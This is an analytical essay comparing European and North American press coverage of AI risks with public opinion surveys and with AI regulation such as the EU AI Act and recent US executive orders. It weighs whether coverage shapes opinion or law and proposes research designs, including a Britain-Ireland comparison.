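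On other political subjects, framing effects often shrink within days or weeks. Newspaper readers may be affected more than participants in an experiment because they see the same theme repeatedly, or less because they also see stories that contradict it. Hou and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure could have effects that would not show up in a single session.

### Americans and Britons are more negative

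In the most recent comparison of public opinion, the pollster Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and seven other European countries. Dessewffy (2026), in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, reports that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons say AI's effects on society are already negative, compared with 35% in continental Europe. He gives no interview dates, but the interviews took place before 5 August 2026, when he and Soma Fuxreiter published results in Hungarian. If the sample was split evenly, each country had about 1,550 respondents, and the gap between Americans and Britons is barely larger than chance would produce, while the gap between either of them and continental Europe is far larger.

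Dessewffy concludes that many continental Europeans have not made up their minds, because between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they did not know. He does not give the same figure for Americans or Britons. In YouGov's August 2025 survey of nine countries, which allows that comparison, between 33% and 40% of people in every country were neither positive nor negative. On that evidence, Americans are about as likely as Germans or Italians to be neutral, and the countries differ mainly in how everyone else divides between positive and negative.

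People in the English-speaking countries surveyed were more pessimistic about AI than those in the continental European ones. About 38% of Britons and Americans had a negative view of AI and 25% a positive one, while in Spain 21% were negative and 37% positive. In Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, between 31% and 36% expected AI's drawbacks to outweigh its benefits, compared with 14% to 27% in the five continental countries.

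YouGov's more detailed results fit poorly with the idea that people in each country worry most about the AI risks their newspapers supposedly emphasize. YouGov asked about AI's effect on 17 areas of life, including national democracy, and people in English-speaking countries tended to be more negative across all of them. If European newspapers stressed threats to democracy and shaped their readers' views, continental Europeans should have been more worried than Americans about AI's effect on democracy. When YouGov asked people to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction, only 9% to 16% in each country included AI or robots, while a majority in every country chose nuclear war.

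Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) shows overlap between the two groups. In its surveys from early 2025, about half of adults in the United States, Italy and Greece were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Italians surveyed by YouGov, by contrast, thought AI had slightly improved job security and clearly improved creative culture. The two pollsters asked different questions. Pew also interviewed Italians by telephone, while YouGov uses an online panel, whose members may be more comfortable with technology.

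Question wording also changes the American figure. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), 39% of Americans expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years, compared with the 50% who told Mandate that its effects were already negative. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of such research, finds that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. Comparisons between countries are therefore safest within a single survey that asks everyone the same question.

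### Why a match would not prove influence

Coverage matches public opinion most closely on the anxiety index, which divides the newspapers along roughly the same line as the polls divide the publics. The negative tone of North American coverage is less useful here because Piper and Pearman did not compare it with the tone of European newspapers.

Nine countries are too few to show that coverage shapes opinion, even if the two match. If the countries were independent cases, the correlation between coverage and opinion would still have to exceed about 0.67 before chance became an unlikely explanation. They are not independent, because the English-speaking countries share a language, technology companies, social media and many news stories. Anything else those countries have in common would correlate with public opinion just as well as the tone of their newspapers does.

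The measured differences in coverage may also be too small to explain much. On the 27-country figures, someone who read 100 articles about AI harms would see extinction mentioned about nine times in the European press and seven times in the North American press. If every mention had as much effect as one of Hoes and Gilardi's five headlines and the effect never faded, the two extra mentions would add about 0.1 points on a five-point scale and make Europeans more fearful than North Americans. The calculation barely covers continental Europe, but it shows that a large gap in opinion would need a much larger gap in coverage or some other cause.

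Readers also choose what they read. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people's interest in AI and their own searches for information were central to how aware they were of European rules. Editors have a commercial reason to print what their readers already care about, so readers' opinions can also shape coverage.

People can also judge AI from their own use of it. According to Dessewffy, 65% of Spaniards use an AI chatbot every week, compared with 47% of Americans and 37% of Britons, and Spain is also among the countries warmest towards AI. Use may make people more positive, or positive people may use it more. The gap between Spain and the United States is uncertain, though, because a YouGov survey of almost 25,000 people in 12 countries found that 41% of people in Spain and 37% in the United States used AI weekly for personal activities.

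In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) argue that everyday experience shapes opinion even on distant subjects. In their survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, the belief that AI is beneficial was the strongest predictor of support for its military use. They measured attitudes, not experience, so the role of everyday use is an inference. They also found, to their surprise, that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of military AI. Some of these people may think their country needs it because other countries will have it, which is the reasoning behind the competition frame. Support for restraint would therefore not always rise with worry about AI.

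Local conditions offer another explanation. Dessewffy notes that 63% of Americans say a data centre next door would be bad news, while the share in European countries is a third to a half of that. Annenberg found that American opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months in 2026, while broader views of AI stayed the same. Americans are also the least likely of any nationality surveyed to trust their own government to regulate AI, at 31%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). People who doubt that anyone will control a technology have reason to expect harm from it, regardless of what their newspaper prints.

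The gender gap also points to influences other than national coverage. Men were more positive about AI than women in all nine of Mandate's countries, although men and women in each country can read the same newspapers. Dessewffy suggests that women are more negative because they are the main victims of deepfakes and AI-fuelled harassment.

Changes over time are no easier to interpret. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans, especially young adults, became less favorable towards AI in 2026 after two years of improving attitudes. News coverage in Carma's worldwide sample also became more negative in the first half of that year. Newspapers may have made the public more negative about AI, but lost jobs or bad experiences with chatbots could have had that effect on both readers and reporters.

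A better test would give people in several countries free subscriptions to randomly chosen newspapers, then survey them repeatedly over the following months. If Germans who received a newspaper with alarming coverage of AI became more worried about it than Germans who received one with calmer coverage, and remained so, the newspaper would be the likely cause.

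## How is coverage related to the rules each side has made?

The European Union (EU) has a general law on AI, and the United States does not. Newspaper coverage probably did little to cause that difference. The EU proposed its law 19 months before ChatGPT set off a surge in coverage, so the surge cannot have prompted the proposal. The law may have changed coverage afterwards, but the published figures offer little evidence of this, since European and North American outlets wrote about rights almost equally often. The two sides' rules have moved closer together, as the EU has postponed much of its law and the American government has begun to influence when companies release their most advanced models.

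### The European rules

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk they pose. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, lists three tiers: "unacceptable", "high-risk" and "limited risk". The law bans unacceptable uses, such as social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must meet strict requirements before companies can sell them. For limited-risk systems such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with a machine.

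During negotiations on the EU's AI Act, the European Parliament and the member states' governments added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. They adopted the Act in 2024, and the EU published it that July.

The aims in Article 1 of the AI Act include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law, as well as a working single market, wider use of AI and support for innovation. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page combines the same concerns, describing a law that addresses the risks of AI and "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". A reporter who repeated this description would therefore use the competition frame as well as write about risk.

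Competitiveness has since become more prominent. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The EU published the final version on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), nine days before the high-risk rules were due to start. *Artificial Intelligence*, a web announcement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The amendments also tightened the law by banning AI practices that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

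Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that politicians spoke of simplification, lighter burdens and Europe's competitiveness, but calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding and that the EU has only gained time. A newspaper could therefore accurately report either a retreat from regulation or a delay that leaves most of the rules in place.

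### The American rules

The United States has relied on presidential orders and state laws. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an order that covered discrimination and privacy as well as dangerous uses of AI. Most of it gave instructions to government agencies. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from a think tank critical of Trump, counts only two main kinds of regulation in the order, on AI and cloud-computing companies. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

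Some states then passed laws of their own, on both catastrophic risks and rights. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), another think tank, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the recent and pending ones. SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Colorado's 2024 law, which its legislators later postponed, was about discrimination by automated systems.

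Trump opposed this patchwork. In December 2025 he signed an order on overriding state AI laws with federal policy, which Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) describes as a forerunner of the order he signed on 2 June 2026. The text of the June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens with the competition frame. It attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It then sets up a voluntary testing framework with three parts:

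1. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities.
2. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
3. Developers and the government choose those partners together.

That part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in July it received approval for a broad launch. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

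*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis on the legal website Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two are not independent judgements, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* reaches the same conclusion. A June article in Just Security argued that the order creates no mandatory licence, and that courts would block one without a basis in statute.

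The government and its critics can both be right, because the order creates no licence but the government could still restrict a model through export controls, which rest on an existing statute. In news reports, "voluntary framework" is the government's description and "licensing" is its critics'. Axios' *AI+ Government* used a third term, "shadow AI policy", for a series of interventions in individual companies made without clear rules.

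### Three ways to connect coverage and law

Newspapers may influence rules through agenda setting. In 2006 the political scientists Stefaan Walgrave and Peter Van Aelst reviewed studies of its effect on politicians and found conflicting results. They argued that the effect depends on the issue, the outlet, the kind of coverage and the political situation. Coverage that prompts a minister to give a speech has also had much less influence than coverage that leads to a change in the law.

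Rules can also influence newspapers. In 1990 the political scientist Lance Bennett proposed that American journalists "index" their coverage to official debate, so that the range of opinions in the news follows the range among leading politicians. If he is right, reporters will cover whether AI threatens rights while politicians are arguing about it, and critics outside government will find it harder to get into the news once that argument stops. In 2024 Christopher Wlezien and Stuart Soroka argued more broadly, from American data, that news coverage both reflects and influences policy and public opinion.

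Finally, other factors may shape both coverage and law, such as a country's political culture, how its media are organised, and whether the leading AI companies are based there.

| Explanation | Expected timing | Another sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| News shapes rules | Coverage of a risk grows before officials act on it | Legislators cite news reports, and the rules deal with the risks newspapers stressed |
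| Rules shape news | Coverage changes after officials propose, adopt or postpone a rule | The change is largest where the rule applies, and reporters quote the officials involved |
| A common cause shapes both | Differences in coverage and law existed before there were any AI rules | Older subjects, such as data protection, show the same differences |

These tests should start before a law's adoption, because reporters cover a law for years before it takes effect and companies adapt to it early. The AI Act probably began to affect coverage by 2021, and perhaps as early as 2018, when the Commission set up an expert group to advise it on AI.

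### Did coverage come first?

The surge in coverage came too late to explain the EU's AI Act, because the proposal was already before the European Parliament and the member states when ChatGPT appeared.

Older news stories could still have mattered. ProPublica published its investigation of COMPAS in 2016, and criticism of facial recognition grew sharply in American and British outlets in 2019. But much of this reporting was American, and Congress passed no comparable law, so stories about biased software were probably not enough to produce legislation on their own. They may have had more effect in Brussels because officials there were already looking for something to regulate, which fits the view that agenda setting depends on the political situation.

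Coverage had a better chance of influencing the chapter on general-purpose models, because ChatGPT came out during the negotiations. By February 2023, Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, was citing ChatGPT to argue for tougher rules, according to Reuters. But the member states' governments had agreed on 6 December 2022, less than a week after the launch, to a negotiating position that covered general-purpose AI, so they must have drafted it before ChatGPT came out. Legislators could also try ChatGPT for themselves, so it may have influenced them independently of newspaper coverage.

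The timing of Biden's order fits agenda setting better. He signed it 11 months after the launch of ChatGPT and five months after the statement on extinction. But White House officials had been meeting the heads of the leading AI companies since the spring, so those companies could make their case directly. Trump revoked the order after taking office in 2025, and no study of coverage suggests that newspapers had lost interest in the risks of AI just before then.

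The June 2026 order poses a similar problem. The Center for American Progress traces it to Anthropic's April announcement that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. The announcement reached reporters and officials at the same time, so coverage and policy would have moved together even if neither affected the other. To show that newspapers influenced the order, researchers would need evidence of what officials read and when they changed their minds, perhaps from interviews, internal emails or drafts of the order.

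Some evidence suggests that rules shape news coverage, but it is incomplete. Reporters at the EU leaders' meeting in Dublin wrote mostly about what was on the leaders' agenda, and Trump's posts about a "hoax" led to many stories about his views. Neither case shows whether the emphasis lasted afterward.

In January 2024, privacy was a smaller theme overall than the manipulation of public opinion in the four continental newspapers that González-Arias and López-García studied. EU negotiators had reached political agreement on the AI Act only the month before, so coverage of rights should have been near a peak. A law can therefore dominate officials' work without dominating what newspapers write about risk, but one month of coverage, with no earlier month for comparison, cannot show whether the Act had any effect.

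### Did the Brussels press repeat the Commission's case?

*European Union Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tolepbergen, 2023), a master's thesis from the Jagiellonian University, compares how the European Commission and the press framed AI regulation. It covers 18 Commission documents and 53 articles from the *Financial Times*, *Politico*, *The Economist* and Reuters. Tolepbergen chose these outlets because EU decision-makers had named them the most influential in a poll, so if the press influenced the AI Act, they were the most likely to have done so.

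Tolepbergen coded each text for the four elements of Entman's definition of a frame. The problem could be the opportunities of AI, its dangers or both. The cause could be technical progress, international competition or big technology companies. The judgement could be that regulation was desirable, undesirable or acceptable with further work, and the remedies included investment and cooperation. Software then grouped texts with similar codes, and Tolepbergen treated each group as a frame, which gave three frames for the Commission and four for the press.

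The table adds up the frames that contain each element. It treats every text as typical of its group, so the percentages are approximate.

| Element | Commission (18 documents) | Press (53 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of AI | 100% | 11% |
| Dangers of AI | 56% | 100% |
| International competition as a cause | 28% | 19% |
| Big technology companies as a cause | 0% | 30% |
| Regulation desirable without reservations | 100% | 42% or 51% |
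| Investment as part of the remedy | 72% | 11% |

The fifth row has two figures for the press because the thesis is inconsistent. Its text puts 40% of the articles in a frame that calls for careful planning and 30% in one that supports regulation outright, but its summary table reverses the two figures. Either way, at least about half of the articles warned the Commission against moving too fast.

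The Commission mostly argued that Europe needed rules to enjoy the benefits of AI, while the press mostly argued that AI was dangerous and often added that badly planned rules could be harmful too. Tolepbergen concludes that the Commission's frames are present in the press but that journalists did not replicate them, probably because they were themselves cautious about a powerful and mysterious technology.

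The row on technology companies is the most relevant to the common view of Europe. The press criticized corporate power more than the officials who wrote the law did. At least one Commission speech mentioned powerful technology companies, but the subject was not typical of any group of documents. Vocabulary differed in a similar way. The Commission's keywords included "European values", "trust" and "human rights", while those of the press included "discrimination", "surveillance" and "algorithmic bias". Both sets concern rights, but the press named the harms more often.

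This is evidence against a simple version of the idea that rules shape news, in which reporters repeat what the lawmaker tells them. It is weaker evidence against Bennett's version, because he expected news to reflect disagreement among officials, and the Commission was only one of several official sources. The articles reported an American view of the EU's approach as "heavy-handed" and "innovation-killing", and the EU's own privacy watchdogs wanted stricter limits on facial recognition than the Commission had proposed. If most of the criticism in the articles came from officials like these, the coverage fits Bennett's version. Coding the source of each criticism would show whether it did.

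The thesis cannot show which side influenced the other, because it pools texts from several years. Tolepbergen coded every text alone and checked the coding in a second round within two weeks, so there is no measure of whether another coder would have agreed. The stated period ends in 2022, but some of the Reuters reports cited are about ChatGPT and date from early 2023. Tolepbergen left out national newspapers because national AI strategies might have influenced them. *Le Monde* or *Süddeutsche Zeitung* may have followed the Commission more closely than the *Financial Times* did.

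The warnings about haste resemble the arguments that politicians made for the 2026 amendments. Years of such articles in the outlets that Brussels officials read may have made postponement more acceptable. But some of those warnings came from industry representatives, who could lobby the Commission directly, so the newspapers may only have repeated an argument that officials were hearing anyway.

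### Does the Act explain Europe's coverage of rights?

Allaham and colleagues suggest that debate about the Act may explain why Europe's left-leaning press emphasizes rights, but this is conjecture. They say that explaining differences between political groups is beyond the scope of their descriptive study, and few of their European articles came from left-leaning outlets.

Their own figures for other regions allow a rough check. If the Act had made European outlets write more about rights, they should cover rights more than outlets in places without such a law.

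| Region | Share of harm articles that mention legal and rights harms |
|---|---|
| Oceania | 38.3% |
| Africa | 34.6% |
| Europe | 34.3% |
| North America | 32.9% |
| Asia | 29.5% |

Oceania (Australia and New Zealand) had the highest share, and neither country had a general AI law. Its sample is small, so its lead over Europe could just about be due to chance. Even so, Europe's share is ordinary. The four African countries in the sample, like Australia and New Zealand, had no general AI law, and their share is almost identical to Europe's.

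The Act could still have had an effect that these figures don't show. The European sample is mostly British, so most of its articles come from outside the Act's territory. Outlets also report on foreign laws, and Paganoni and Becerra found the Act prominent even in a Spanish-language sample that was largely Latin American. If the Act raised coverage of rights worldwide, a comparison between regions would not show it. Monthly figures would be more informative, since a worldwide rise after the political agreement of December 2023 would suggest that the Act had an effect even if Europe did not lead.

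### Culture, media and the location of companies

Older laws give some support to the common-cause explanation. The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, before AI was a major subject for legislators, and the United States has no equivalent federal law. In those years the German press was already reporting critically on how organisations used personal data. A long-standing concern with privacy could therefore have influenced both the AI Act and some European reporting.

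Political culture is hard to test as an explanation, because almost any difference between two countries can be called cultural after the fact. A proper test would need a measure of culture from before the AI debate, such as surveys from about 2010 on whether people wanted the state to regulate new technology. Researchers could then check whether that measure predicts both coverage and law across many countries.

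In 2004 the media scholars Daniel Hallin and Paolo Mancini described three types of media system among Western democracies. Britain, Ireland, the United States and Canada belong to a type with strongly commercial newspapers. Germany and the Netherlands belong to a second type, while Spain, Italy and France are closer to a third, in which newspapers have stronger ties to political parties. Grouping these countries by AI law gives a different result. Germany and Spain have different media systems but the same AI Act, and Ireland has the Act although its newspapers are of the same broad type as America's.

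The location of AI companies is a more plausible explanation for the link between coverage and rules. Newspapers tend to cover local employers as business news, and governments tend to protect them. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for lighter rules on the models behind chatbots, when France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha. If this explanation is right, French and German newspapers should have treated these models as a business opportunity more often than newspapers in EU countries without such companies.

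California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, yet it passed SB 53 before most other states had acted on advanced models. Where companies are based may affect what a government can do more than whether it chooses to regulate. The US government could restrict the release of Anthropic's models because the company is American, whereas a European government would have had far less control over it.

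The legislatures of California and Texas have also made different choices about AI, although residents of both states can read the same *New York Times* and *Wall Street Journal*. Local newspapers may differ, but so do the parties in power, the local industries and the interest groups. Since national coverage cannot explain a difference between two states that share it, there is less reason to assume that it explains a difference between Europe and the United States.

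### Britain and Ireland

Comparing Britain and Ireland is a promising way to test whether AI law affects coverage, because they have different AI laws but similar media systems, a common language and much of the same news. Irish readers buy Irish editions of British newspapers. The AI Act applies in Ireland, which belongs to the EU. Britain left the EU in January 2020, before the Commission proposed the Act, and has no general AI law. If their coverage diverged as the Act progressed, the law would be a more plausible cause than language or newspaper traditions.

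Ireland is also a useful case because it is only one of 27 EU member states, so its newspapers can have had very little influence on the content of the Act. Agenda setting therefore could not easily explain a match between Irish coverage and the Act, but it could explain a match between American coverage and American rules.

The comparison should measure change over time. Suppose that the share of harm articles mentioning rights rose from 32% to 40% in Irish newspapers as the Act was adopted, and from 33% to 36% in British ones. The extra 5-point rise in Ireland would be an estimate of the Act's effect, if the two shares would otherwise have changed equally. This method also removes any constant difference between the countries. One probably exists, because Google and Meta have their European headquarters in Dublin and the Irish data protection authority supervises them on behalf of the EU.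 Irish newspapers may have written more about privacy than British ones for that reason alone.

Researchers should also separate articles that mention the Act from those that do not. A report on the Act's passage will mention rights because the law does, and many such reports would raise the Irish figure even if journalists' thinking about AI had not changed. An increase in references to rights in ordinary stories, such as one about a supermarket that uses facial recognition, would be stronger evidence of a change.

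Allaham and colleagues have collected many of the articles needed. Their sample includes 4,846 British and 1,320 Irish articles from January 2022 to October 2024, but they published one combined result for Europe. Two other multi-country studies, by Zai and colleagues and by Sanguinetti and Palomo, include no Irish newspapers.

The existing sample is only big enough to detect a large effect. If outlets in both countries mentioned harm at the average rate for the whole study, about 500 Irish and 1,840 British articles would mention it. The margin of error on a simple comparison would be about 5 percentage points. Splitting each country's articles into an earlier and a later half, to compare the changes, would raise it to about 9 points, and similarities between articles from the same outlet would raise it further. An effect of 5 points, as in the example, would be too small to detect. The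 sample also begins nine months after the proposal, so it has no earlier articles for comparison. A licensed archive that included *The Irish Times* and the *Irish Independent* from 2018 would solve both problems.

Even then, the result would probably understate the Act's influence. British companies that sell AI systems in the EU must comply with it, so British business reporters have reason to cover it too. A finding of no difference could mean that the Act affected neither country's newspapers or that it affected both equally.

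Researchers could use the same archive for two further checks. If reporters follow officials, extinction should have become a more common theme in Britain than in Ireland in November 2023, the month of the British summit on AI safety. If coverage follows the law, Irish reports on AI rules should have focused more on costs and competitiveness after the Commission proposed its amendments in November 2025. Researchers would have to treat the period from July 2026 separately, because Ireland then took over the rotating presidency of the EU's Council of ministers and hosted the leaders' meeting on AI, which gave its newspapers a domestic reason to cover EU policy that British ones lacked.
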